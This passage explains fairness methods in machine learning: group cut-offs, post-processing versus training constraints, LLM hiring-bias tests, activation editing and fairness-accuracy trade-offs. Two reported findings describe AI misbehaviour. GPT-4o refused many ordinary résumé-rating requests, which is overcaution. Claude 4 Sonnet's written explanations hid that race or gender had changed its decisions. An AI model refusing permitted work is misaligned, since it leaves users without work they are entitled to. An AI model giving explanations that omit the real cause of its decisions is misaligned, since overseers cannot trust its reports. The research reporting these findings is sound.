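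The developer can collect data from the second city and train again. Changing the limit also means retraining, because a constrained model is tied to the limit chosen before training, as Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) note in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. This makes adjusting the cut-offs an attractive alternative for a large model.

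## How can a finished model be corrected without retraining it?

The simplest form of post-processing keeps the model's scores and gives each group its own cut-off. An employer who wants equal selection rates can select the same top-scoring share of each group. To equalize error rates, the employer also has to know how each group's errors change as its cut-off moves.

### Two groups, two curves

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how these errors change with the cut-off. Each point stands for one cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. A very high cut-off accepts nobody, so its point is at 0% on both axes. As the cut-off falls, the point moves up and to the right until the model accepts everybody. The curve of a useless score follows the diagonal, where qualified and unqualified people have the same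 chance of acceptance. The further a curve bends above the diagonal, the better the score separates them. Hardt and colleagues draw a separate curve for each group, since a score may predict better for one group than for another.

Suppose an employer applies one cut-off to everyone and gets the rates in the first row of this table. The other rows show two successive corrections.

| Rule | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
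|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Lower cut-off for B | 80% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Lower cut-off for B, random changes in A | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

With one cut-off for both groups, the employer misses 40% of B's qualified applicants but only 20% of A's. Lowering B's cut-off moves the rule along B's ROC curve, raising B's true positive rate to 80% and its false positive rate to 40%. The rule now satisfies equal opportunity because it gives both groups the same true positive rate, and it does so with two fixed cut-offs and no randomness.

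Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so A's has to rise from 30% to 40% while its true positive rate stays at 80%. No single cut-off can do this, because lowering A's cut-off would also accept more of its qualified applicants. The employer can instead keep the model's decision for a random 80% of A's applicants, then accept another 16% and reject the remaining 4% regardless of their scores. A's true positive rate is then 0.8 × 80% + 16% = 80%, and its false positive rate is 0.8 × 30% + 16% = 40%.

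Of every 1,000 qualified applicants from A, 32 lose their place by chance and 32 others gain one. Of every 1,000 unqualified applicants from A, the employer now accepts 400 instead of 300. This makes decisions about A less accurate and leaves decisions about B unchanged.

The employer could choose another pair of rates for both groups, but that pair must lie on or below both curves. The best pairs therefore follow the lower curve at each point, so the group that the score predicts worst limits how well the employer can do for everyone. Hardt and colleagues measured the effect on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. Their example lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score avoid default. With equal opportunity across four racial groups, the lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit. With equalised odds it kept 80.2%, because it could no longer benefit from the score's better predictions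 for white borrowers.

### Who faces the lottery

Rejecting 4% of A's applicants at random would exclude some of its best candidates. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by randomising between two cut-offs. Applicants above the higher cut-off always pass, those below the lower one always fail, and those in between pass or fail by chance. For example, if a strict cut-off gives A rates of 60% and 10%, and a lenient one gives 100% and 70%, choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives 80% and 40%.

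This protects the top scorers but can change more decisions. In the example, it changes the outcome for 20% of A's qualified applicants, compared with 6.4% when the lottery covers everybody. The method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) picks target rates for each group from the region under that group's ROC curve, then finds the mixture of cut-offs that reaches them with the fewest expected changes to decisions.

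The same method can handle predictive parity, which is harder to enforce because it compares ratios. The program tries a series of values for the share of accepted people who are qualified, using the same value for every group. Fixing this value makes the condition linear, so standard software can solve the problem. On the COMPAS data and census income data, Jiang and Dobriban approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. This result is compatible with the impossibility proofs because Jiang and Dobriban allowed some gap between groups on each measure. How small those gaps can be still depends on how much the base rates differ.

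Applying group-specific cut-offs requires each new applicant's group as well as the score, whereas the reductions method needs group membership only during training.

### Is it as good as training with a constraint?

Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a model after training loses little if its score is close to the ideal score, which is the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person. To measure closeness, they compare the shares of people each score places above a cut-off, within each group and separately for people with and without the outcome. If these shares differ by at most d at every cut-off, the corrected model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible fair model by at most 2√2 × d. For example, if d is one percentage point and the loss counts errors, the corrected model's error rate is at most about 2.8 percentage points higher.

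A developer cannot tell from the theorem whether a real score is close enough. Many researchers assumed that post-processing was too simple to be the best method and proposed alternatives. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors made the alternatives look better than they were. Some comparisons gave the alternative a better underlying model, and others allowed it to leave part of the gap open while requiring post-processing to close it completely.

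They remove the first error with a step they call unprocessing, which takes the constrained model's scores and sets a cut-off for each group purely to maximise accuracy. Suppose a model trained under a constraint is 78% accurate with a small gap, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a large one, so neither is plainly better. If unprocessing brings the constrained model to only 80%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and correcting it should give the better result at any permitted gap. For the second error, they wrote a program that finds the best cut-offs for whatever gap the developer allows.

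Cruz and Hardt combined each of four standard learning algorithms with each of five fairness methods, including the reductions method. They trained 50 versions of each of the 20 combinations, or 1,000 models per test, and ran 11 tests on six data sets. The main tests used US census data on 0.6 to 2.3 million people in four racial groups to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health coverage. In each test they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, adjusted its cut-offs to meet a range of limits on the gap in error rates between groups, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on data held back for the comparison.

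The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Setting the cut-offs also added little time, while training with exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as training the plain model.

Training-time methods can still be useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores, which post-processing could then use. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

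### A case where correction fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed a case in which correcting the model afterwards does no better than guessing. Half of the applicants are qualified. Group membership predicts who is qualified with 95% accuracy. A test predicts it with 90% accuracy and has the same error rates in both groups. When the two disagree, group membership is the better guide, so the most accurate classifier ignores the test and accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other.

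The classifier's output now contains only the applicant's group. Equalised odds requires that applicants with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their group. Post-processing can therefore only give every applicant the same chance, and half of its decisions are wrong. A constraint during training would have led the model to use the test, which is 90% accurate and satisfies equalised odds.

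The failure depends on the model having produced only a yes or no. If it had reported probabilities, the scores would have kept the test result:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly qualified group | 68% | 99% |
| Mostly unqualified group | 1% | 32% |

A cut-off of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second accepts exactly the people who passed, using information the classifier had discarded.

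Having a model's probabilities is not always enough to correct it. Woodworth and colleagues also considered models restricted to a single feature. Training such a model selects group membership and discards the test, even when the developer asks for probabilities, so changing the cut-offs afterwards cannot recover the test's information. The researchers recommend constraining the model during training and then using fresh data to correct the remaining gap.

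How often this happens in practice depends on the quality of the scores. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of it in their data. They suggest that gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, predicts so well from tables of facts about people that its scores are probably close to ideal. They did not test images or text and measured only gaps in error rates.

In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi still held that post-processing often loses much accuracy and that training-time methods offer better trade-offs. Their analysis of demographic parity shows where the loss comes from. Rejecting someone with a 52% chance of being qualified adds only 0.04 expected errors, because accepting that person would have carried a 48% chance of error. Rejecting someone with a 90% chance adds 0.8. Post-processing therefore loses little accuracy when the decisions it changes were close calls.

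Sakata and Fukuchi add a penalty during training that pulls the features the model computes towards the decision boundary of the strictest fair classifier, so that more people fall close to it. Users can then change the permitted fairness gap by moving the cut-offs, without retraining the model. On real data, the method gave better trade-offs than the post-processing method they compared it with, and about as good as those of training-time methods. It requires control of the original training, which a firm that buys its model does not have.

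### Gaps that shrank and gaps that grew

A firm that has bought its model is more likely to use a ready-made tool, such as ThresholdOptimizer in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied it to eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources, covering areas that include criminal justice, lending, health and education. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 cases.

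Under a demographic parity constraint, the gap between the most and least selected groups shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points, but grew in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been under 5 points. The table shows some of the results, including two that Narla measured again in a different way.

| Data and model | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results, gradient boosting | 35.1 | 3.0 |
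| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, counting only groups of 30 or more | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| Mathematics students, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, with cut-offs set on held-out data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The apparent failure on COMPAS comes from tiny groups. The test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single decision could determine the whole gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases.

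The remaining case, the mathematics students, has a different cause. The tool set the cut-offs on the same records that trained the model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores look far more clear-cut on those records than on new people. Choosing the cut-offs on records not used in training almost closed the gap. Holding back records helped less with the other two types of model in the cases Narla checked, which partly supports the tool's usual practice of setting cut-offs on the training records.

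There is only weak evidence that correction does harm where gaps are already small. One of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two came from the same loan data, which grouped businesses by type, such as partnerships and corporations, rather than people by a protected characteristic. The finding justifies measuring the gap before and after any correction, but it does not show that correction does harm whenever the gap is below 5 points.

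Correction can also narrow a gap while making outcomes worse. On data from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. After correction the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%, although only 20% defaulted. This is an extreme form of levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group.

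The constraint may not be the only cause. The uncorrected models used the standard cut-off of 0.5, while Narla set the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight however rare one of them is. That change alone can make a model predict default much more often. It also affects the measured loss of accuracy, which reached 15.9 percentage points in one case. On the same data, another model closed slightly more of its gap and lost 1 point.

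### When there are only so many places

Changing the cut-offs usually changes how many people a system selects, which is a problem for a hospital with a fixed number of beds or an employer with time for 50 interviews. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, study this situation using one cut-off for everyone, because they regard group-specific ones as unlawful in US hiring and lending. Their method first looks for the cut-off that minimises

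α × FNR + β × FPR + γ × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, and the weights α, β and γ express how much each problem matters to the user. If that cut-off would select too many people, the method raises it until the number fits.

Singh and colleagues tried 9,000 combinations of settings on data about income, reoffending and diabetes. In 80.8% of them, the limit on how many people could be selected set the cut-off. The fairness weight had no effect in those cases, because with a single cut-off the ranking and the number of places already determine who is selected. Raising the limit from 10% to 30% of people made a much larger difference, increasing the average true positive rate from 25.5% to 52.5%.

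When 25% of people could be selected, their method found 70% of the positive cases in the income data, 41% in COMPAS and 44% in the diabetes data, compared with about 25% for random selection. But the gap in true positive rates between groups was 25 percentage points in the income data and 32 in COMPAS, so most of the inequality remained.

Singh and colleagues also report that equalised odds did no better than random selection under the same limit, and conclude that strict fairness can destroy a model's usefulness when places are scarce. That conclusion is too strong. The final rule in the table of groups A and B accepts 80% of qualified and 40% of unqualified people in both groups. If 40% of all applicants are qualified, it accepts 56% of applicants. An employer with places for only 25% could draw lots among those accepted, which preserves equalised odds and selects 36% of the qualified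 applicants and 18% of the unqualified. Random selection from all applicants would select 25% of each, which is clearly worse. The version of equalised odds that Singh and colleagues tested appears to have been a poor one.

### Models that answer in words

Large language models can screen a résumé by answering "yes" or "no", which leaves no score to compare with a cut-off. An employer could ask the model for a rating from 1 to 10, or randomly change some of the yes-or-no answers, as in the example of group A. Either correction would require each applicant's group and a record of who turned out to be qualified, but the only clue to the group in a résumé is often the applicant's name. Employers therefore tend to change the model's instructions or the résumé.

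Researchers test these remedies by giving a model the same résumé under different names. A gap in the results means that the name changed the decision. This test is narrower than comparing selection rates across groups, since a model that ignored names could still select groups unequally if their résumés differed.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions against bias, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a test with little more than a résumé, the instructions almost eliminated differences by race and gender. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Differences in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and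 female candidates. With a description of Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11 under the same instructions.

The gaps were hard to predict. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the employer asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but similar gaps remained after they removed it. They showed that the instructions were unreliable but did not establish why.

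The written reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender for 63 résumés, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

### Editing what the model represents

An instruction asks a model not to use information that it still has. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while reading a text. Their method has four steps:

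1. Run the model on texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction in the space of activations that tracks race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' averages along this direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, move every activation to the midpoint along this direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

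The method replaces an activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the groups average 2 and −1, the midpoint is 0.5, so activations at 1.7 and −0.8 both move to 0.5. The method does the same for gender.

Karvonen and Marks applied this to four models whose internal numbers are public. The gaps fell to less than 1 percentage point in most settings and never exceeded 2.5. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The editing also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse, even though the directions came from artificial texts unrelated to colleges.

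In an earlier attempt, Nguyen and Tan, whom Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, but their method transferred poorly to prompts with different wording. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it.

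### Later tests of prompts and redaction

An employer using a closed model can remove candidates' names from their résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared this with telling models to ignore names and gender. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models rate the candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. With the instruction, the gap was 0.14, and the change was not statistically significant. The test used only one wording of the instruction, but it supports the earlier finding that such instructions are unreliable.

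Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole difference. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the placeholder made the male and female versions of each résumé identical. Real résumés also contain colleges, clubs and hobbies, and Karvonen and Marks's experiment with alumni groups shows that a model can respond to those clues too. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, which Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute to its safety filter.

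The direction of the bias can change from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either had no significant racial gap or favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. That result may not hold for a real employer, because the prompts did not describe company culture or demand only the best candidates. Adding these kinds of detail brought back the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

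A correction fitted to one model can therefore be wrong for its successor. An employer who offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias with a fixed bonus for Black applicants, and kept the bonus after switching to any of the later models, would have created or widened a gap in the opposite direction.

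## How much accuracy does fairness cost?

A fairness constraint limits which models training can select. If the most accurate model already satisfies the constraint, the constraint does not reduce accuracy. Otherwise, the constraint is binding, and training selects the most accurate of the remaining models. That model may be as accurate as the unconstrained optimum, but it cannot be more accurate on the data used to find that optimum.

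The argument applies only to that data, with those labels and that measure of accuracy. A constrained model may be more accurate on new people, for instance because the constraint stopped it from fitting quirks of the training data. It may also be more accurate if the recorded labels are wrong. The size of any loss depends heavily on which gap the constraint limits.

### A perfect predictor

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A are qualified but only 20 in group B. A model that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but its selection rates are 50% and 20%, so it violates demographic parity.

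To satisfy demographic parity, the employer must select the same percentage of people from each group. At 35%, the model must reject 15 qualified people from A and accept 15 unqualified people from B. At 20%, it rejects 30 qualified people from A, and at 50%, it accepts 30 unqualified people from B. At any rate s between 20% and 50%, the model makes (50 − s) errors in A and (s − 20) in B, a total of 30, so accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. Rates outside that range produce more errors. For example, a rate of 10% produces 50.

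No method can avoid this loss. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the general rule that under demographic parity, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 15% here. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a similar lower bound on the two groups' joint error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. A looser limit reduces accuracy less. The most accurate way to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 is to accept 50 people from A and 40 from B, which makes 20 errors and lowers accuracy by 10 points.

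A perfect model already satisfies equalised odds, so requiring it doesn't reduce accuracy. With an imperfect model, the requirement can be expensive, as it was for the lender in Hardt and colleagues' example.

### The frontier and its margin of error

A developer who can tolerate some gap has a range of options. For the perfect predictor, each point of gap in selection rates that the employer permits saves half a point of accuracy:

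| Permitted gap (points) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

These pairs lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one measure means doing worse on the other. A model with a gap of 10 points and 84% accuracy lies off the frontier, since another model has the same gap and makes fewer errors. When predictions are imperfect, closing the first few points of the gap often reduces accuracy less than closing the last few, because the employer can start by changing borderline decisions.

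Nobody knows where the frontier is on real data, because it depends on the whole population and a developer has only a sample. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it as the smallest gap that any model of a given type can have while reaching a given accuracy across that population. They evaluated one model on two test samples from the COMPAS data and got different curves. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

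Their remedy is a confidence interval around the frontier. They train a single network with the penalty weight λ as an extra input, so a user can trace the whole curve without training dozens of models. They then measure its accuracy and its gap on held-out data and calculate a margin of error for each. Their simplest formula for the accuracy margin is √(ln(2/α)/2n), where n is the number of people and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 people and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way.

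The upper end of the interval is more trustworthy than the lower end. If a model has a gap of 8 points at 80% accuracy, the smallest possible gap at that accuracy is at most 8 points, however badly the developer trained the model. The lower end depends on how far the model falls short of the best possible one, which is unknown. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this shortfall by training a few more models separately and checking whether any do better.

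They applied these intervals to existing methods, using data on incomes and reoffending, photographs of faces, and online comments. The table shows the share of each method's results that were worse than the interval allowed, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

| Method | Results clearly off the frontier |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% |
| A post-processing method | 35% |
| Reductions | 21% |
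| A penalty on a smooth estimate of the gap | 3% |

Part of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness therefore comes from using a poor method. The frontiers also differed between datasets. A gap close to zero was much easier to reach on the online comments than on COMPAS, which is a reason to doubt that a single limit on the gap would suit all uses.

Missing outcomes add further uncertainty, since a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out which frontiers are compatible with these incomplete records. In some cases the records show that the current yes-or-no rule is off the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu and colleagues can then construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

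### Four public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that a model can be made fairer with very little loss of accuracy. It covers programmes that can help only some of the people in need, so they rank everyone by predicted need and start at the top of the list.

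| Programme | Predicted outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for school students in El Salvador | Dropping out | Students old for their grade and others |
| Help for teachers' appeals on the website DonorsChoose | Missing the funding goal | Schools with more and less poverty |

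The first three were projects with government agencies. The researchers devised the fourth themselves from public data so that others could repeat the analysis. The Kansas list had 500 people, the El Salvador list had 10,000 students and the DonorsChoose list had 1,000 appeals.

In these programmes, the true positive rate is the share of people in need whom the list reaches. Without any correction it was very unequal, from 50% higher for white people in Kansas to a disparity of as much as 250% in El Salvador. The researchers equalised it as follows:

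1. Rank the members of each group by score, and note at each position what share of the group's true cases the list has found so far.
2. Merge the groups in order of that share, and stop when the list is full. This settles how many places each group gets.
3. Apply the same split to a later set of people, whose outcomes played no part in choosing it.

Accuracy here means precision, the share of people on the list who had the predicted outcome. If the length of the list is fixed, precision also determines the total number of errors. In all four programmes, the correction changed precision by less than 1 percentage point. In Kansas, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people before the correction, and about equal afterwards.

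None of the four changes in precision was statistically significant. But a test on so few time periods could miss a small loss, so the sizes of the changes are better evidence. These results do not contradict the perfect-predictor example, because Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates, not selection rates.

A fixed number of places may help to explain the result. Suppose groups A and B each include 1,000 people who need help, and a programme with 400 places reaches 150 of them in A and 100 in B. The true positive rate is then 15% for A and 10% for B, so A's rate is 1.5 times B's. Precision is 250/400, or 62.5%. Suppose also that 50% of the people from A near the bottom of the list need help, as do 45% of the people from B just below the cutoff. If the programme moves 53 places from A to B, it loses about 26 people who need help and gains about 24. Both groups now have a true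 positive rate of about 12%, and precision is still 61.8%. The large relative gap closes with little loss of precision because few places have to move, and the people who gain them are almost as likely to need help as the people who lose them.

The same correction would reduce precision more on a longer list, because true cases are rarer further down and the programme has to move more places to find the same number. It would also reduce precision more if the model predicted poorly for B, since many of the places moved would go to people who did not need them. Rodolfa and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. When they varied the length of the list in Kansas, precision was nearly identical with and without the correction at every length, so that test did not show a larger loss on longer lists.

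### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In newer comparisons, too, the loss of accuracy varies by method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested methods on seven data sets, averaging five training runs for each. No method was best everywhere, and ordinary training often matched or beat the methods designed for fairness. Methods that add a fairness penalty had pronounced trade-offs. RandAug, a standard technique that trains on randomly altered copies of images, improved both fairness and accuracy on several data sets, although it was not designed for fairness. The benchmark chose each fairness method's best model by a rule called "fairness without harm", so its results are better evidence of what careful selection can achieve than of how much accuracy a typical attempt loses.

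Overall accuracy also doesn't show who ends up worse off. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), eight methods raised selection rates for the disadvantaged group and lowered them for the other group.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a reason to treat accuracy and fairness as allies. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. Such scores may still be miscalibrated within groups, or unbalanced, so that people with the same outcome get different average scores in each group. Elzayn and Goldin proved that a weighted sum of these two kinds of unfairness equals

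mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

In the example of 200 applicants, group A contains 50 of the 70 qualified people and 50 of the 130 unqualified ones, so the bracket is 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33. A useless score of 0.35 for everybody has a mean squared error of 0.2275 and a total unfairness of 0.075. A better score, with an error of 0.10, has a total unfairness of 0.033. If accuracy stays the same, a correction can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other, and if accuracy falls, the total grows. Elzayn and Goldin found that, on COMPAS, methods from two standard toolkits mostly reduced accuracy and increased total unfairness.

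Unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in the total, so a total near zero may hide large disparities. The total also leaves out demographic parity. The perfect predictor has zero error, and therefore a total of zero, even though there is a 30-point gap in its selection rates.

### When the labels are wrong

All these losses in accuracy are calculated on the assumption that the recorded labels are true. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair models and then use the same labels to measure how much accuracy fairer models lose.

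The records in the perfect-predictor example list 50 qualified people in A and 20 in B, but they may be wrong. Perhaps B also has 50 qualified people, and biased assessors overlooked 30 of them. The table shows the number of errors in 200 decisions if the records are right and if they are wrong in this way.

| Rule | Errors if the records are right | Errors if assessors overlooked 30 people in B |
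|---|---|---|
| Follow the records: 50 from A, 20 from B | 0 | 30 |
| Accept 50 from each, including everyone the assessors overlooked | 30 | 0 |
| Accept 50 from each, choosing B's extra 30 at random | 30 | 37.5 |

A developer who measures accuracy against the records always gets the results in the middle column, where equal selection rates lower accuracy by 15 points. If the last column is correct, a model that finds the overlooked people is 15 points more accurate than one that follows the records. Equal selection rates alone do not produce this gain. If the model cannot tell which of B's rejected members are qualified, accepting 30 more of them at random adds about 11 qualified people and 19 unqualified ones, which increases the number of errors. The constraint improves accuracy only if more than half of the people it adds are qualified.

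Wick and colleagues tested the argument by simulation, because real data sets do not come with a second, unbiased set of labels. In one experiment they treated the outcomes recorded in COMPAS as true and sampled the people so that both groups had the same base rate. They then added bias to the labels, trained several models on the biased version, and scored them against both versions. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate on the biased labels, but they were more accurate than an ordinary model on the original labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

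The result changed when the researchers kept the real difference in base rates. With little label bias, the fair models were less accurate than the ordinary model, even when measured against the original labels. They became more accurate only when the added bias was large enough. The argument therefore holds when labels are biased and the true base rates are close, but not when the labels are sound and the true base rates differ.

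It also depends on the kind of fault in the data. When the training sample itself, and not just its labels, under-represented successful members of the protected group, two standard fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method avoided this by balancing selection rates over a large unlabelled sample without that fault. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found instead that one of the two standard methods, which gives more weight to some training examples, corrected for a skewed sample but not for biased labels. The original experiments were not the strength of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), which reviewers accepted for its ideas while remaining dissatisfied with the execution, according to NeurIPS's review of the paper.

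Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can undo bias in training data. For example, suppose the best possible classifier would accept 90 members of group B, of whom 60 are qualified. If two thirds of the qualified people are missing from the training data, 20 qualified and 30 unqualified people remain. An ordinary model then makes fewer errors on this data by rejecting everyone in B. The equal opportunity constraint prevents this by requiring the model to accept the same share of qualified people in B as in A.

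The most accurate classifier for the true population still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. If qualified people are missing from the data at random, the classifier accepts the same share of those who remain. The same holds if assessors mislabel qualified people at random. So under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate one for the true population. Requiring demographic parity or equalised odds instead gives this result in fewer cases.

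The proof depends on strict assumptions: unlimited data, groups that have equal true base rates and are equally predictable, a large enough group A, and labels that are not too noisy. It also assumes that assessors overlook qualified people at random. If they overlook a particular kind of qualified person, such as those who took time off to raise children, the recorded successes no longer represent the missing ones.

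In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) bases a legal argument on the point about labels. A model that becomes less accurate at predicting arrests does not necessarily become less accurate at predicting crime. Cofone concludes that a trade-off exists only if three conditions all hold: the fairness criterion does not take accuracy into account, the recorded outcome closely tracks what the decision-maker cares about, and the record is unbiased.

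The condition about the criterion goes too far. Cofone argues that equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates. But equal error rates can still be high, and an employer may reach them by making worse decisions about the group that the model predicts better. The other two conditions are sound, and they mean that the cost depends partly on facts about the records. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) say only that fairness avoids the presumed cost "in some cases". Poe and El Mestari (2023) take the opposite view, that the trade-off between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes for groups is an external constraint and not a matter of perspective.

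The records cannot settle the dispute because they are identical in both columns of the table. Settling it requires outside evidence, such as a skills test that the assessors did not mark or the later performance of people they rated poorly.

### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

Even with flawless labels, some people are harder to predict than others. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three theorems about the consequences. It measures fairness by a ratio ε, the average error outside a group b divided by the average error inside it, so ε = 1 means the two errors are equal.

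The theorem about tasks assumes that even the best possible rule makes some errors in group b. Let m be that lowest possible error rate and p the group's share of the population. For any rule with ε of 1 or less,

overall error ≥ ε × m.

If ε is above 1, the right-hand side is also multiplied by (1 − p). The proof is that overall error is the average of the two groups' errors, weighted by size. The error inside b is at least m, and the error outside b is ε times the error inside.

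Suppose group b makes up 20% of the population and has a lowest possible error rate of 10%, while everyone else's could be as low as 2%. The most accurate rule has an overall error rate of 3.6%. Requiring equal error rates would raise everyone else's rate to 10%, since group b's can't go lower, and the overall rate would nearly triple. The extra errors would all fall on people outside group b, without making predictions for group b any more accurate.

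Than sums up the theorem by saying that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", which is too strong. If the lowest possible error rate is 10% in both groups, the most accurate rule also has equal error rates, so the theorem requires no loss of accuracy. The loss comes from the difference in difficulty between groups, not from unavoidable error alone.

Another theorem concerns learning from a limited sample, assuming that a perfect and perfectly fair rule exists and that the labels contain no noise. Even then, for any learning method there is some population on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. To keep the ratio from becoming huge when errors are tiny, Than uses c in place of the error inside b whenever that error is smaller than c. Than interprets the result as proof that disparity is unavoidable, and adds that strict fairness may require exponentially more data.

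Neither conclusion follows from the theorem as stated. A ratio of "at least 1/4" could be 1, which is equality. The claim about data rests on a lower limit for the overall error, (1 − p)c/4. That limit applies to every learning method, fair or not, and holds for any c up to 1, so it does not measure what fairness adds. The remaining result is close to a classic one in learning theory, that without assumptions about the population, no method can guarantee low error from a finite sample. Small groups are harder to learn about, but how much harder depends on the data.

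The theorem about models uses the same inequality as for tasks, but m is now the lowest error in b that a given type of model can reach. A straight-line model may fit most people but miss a curved pattern in one group, however much data the developer collects. A more flexible model or better features can lower m, so this loss of accuracy is avoidable.

Than acknowledges that the size of these effects in practice is an open question. The choice of ratio matters as much here as it did for the perfect predictor. In the example of the 400-place list, the programme reached 15% of the people in need in A and 10% in B, a ratio of 0.67. It missed 85% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94. Than's measure uses the second ratio, so by that measure the list was nearly fair before any correction.

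## Do fairness constraints help the disadvantaged group?

Suppose a screening model finds 80% of the cancers in group A and 60% of those in group B. A constraint that demands equal true positive rates allows either of these results:

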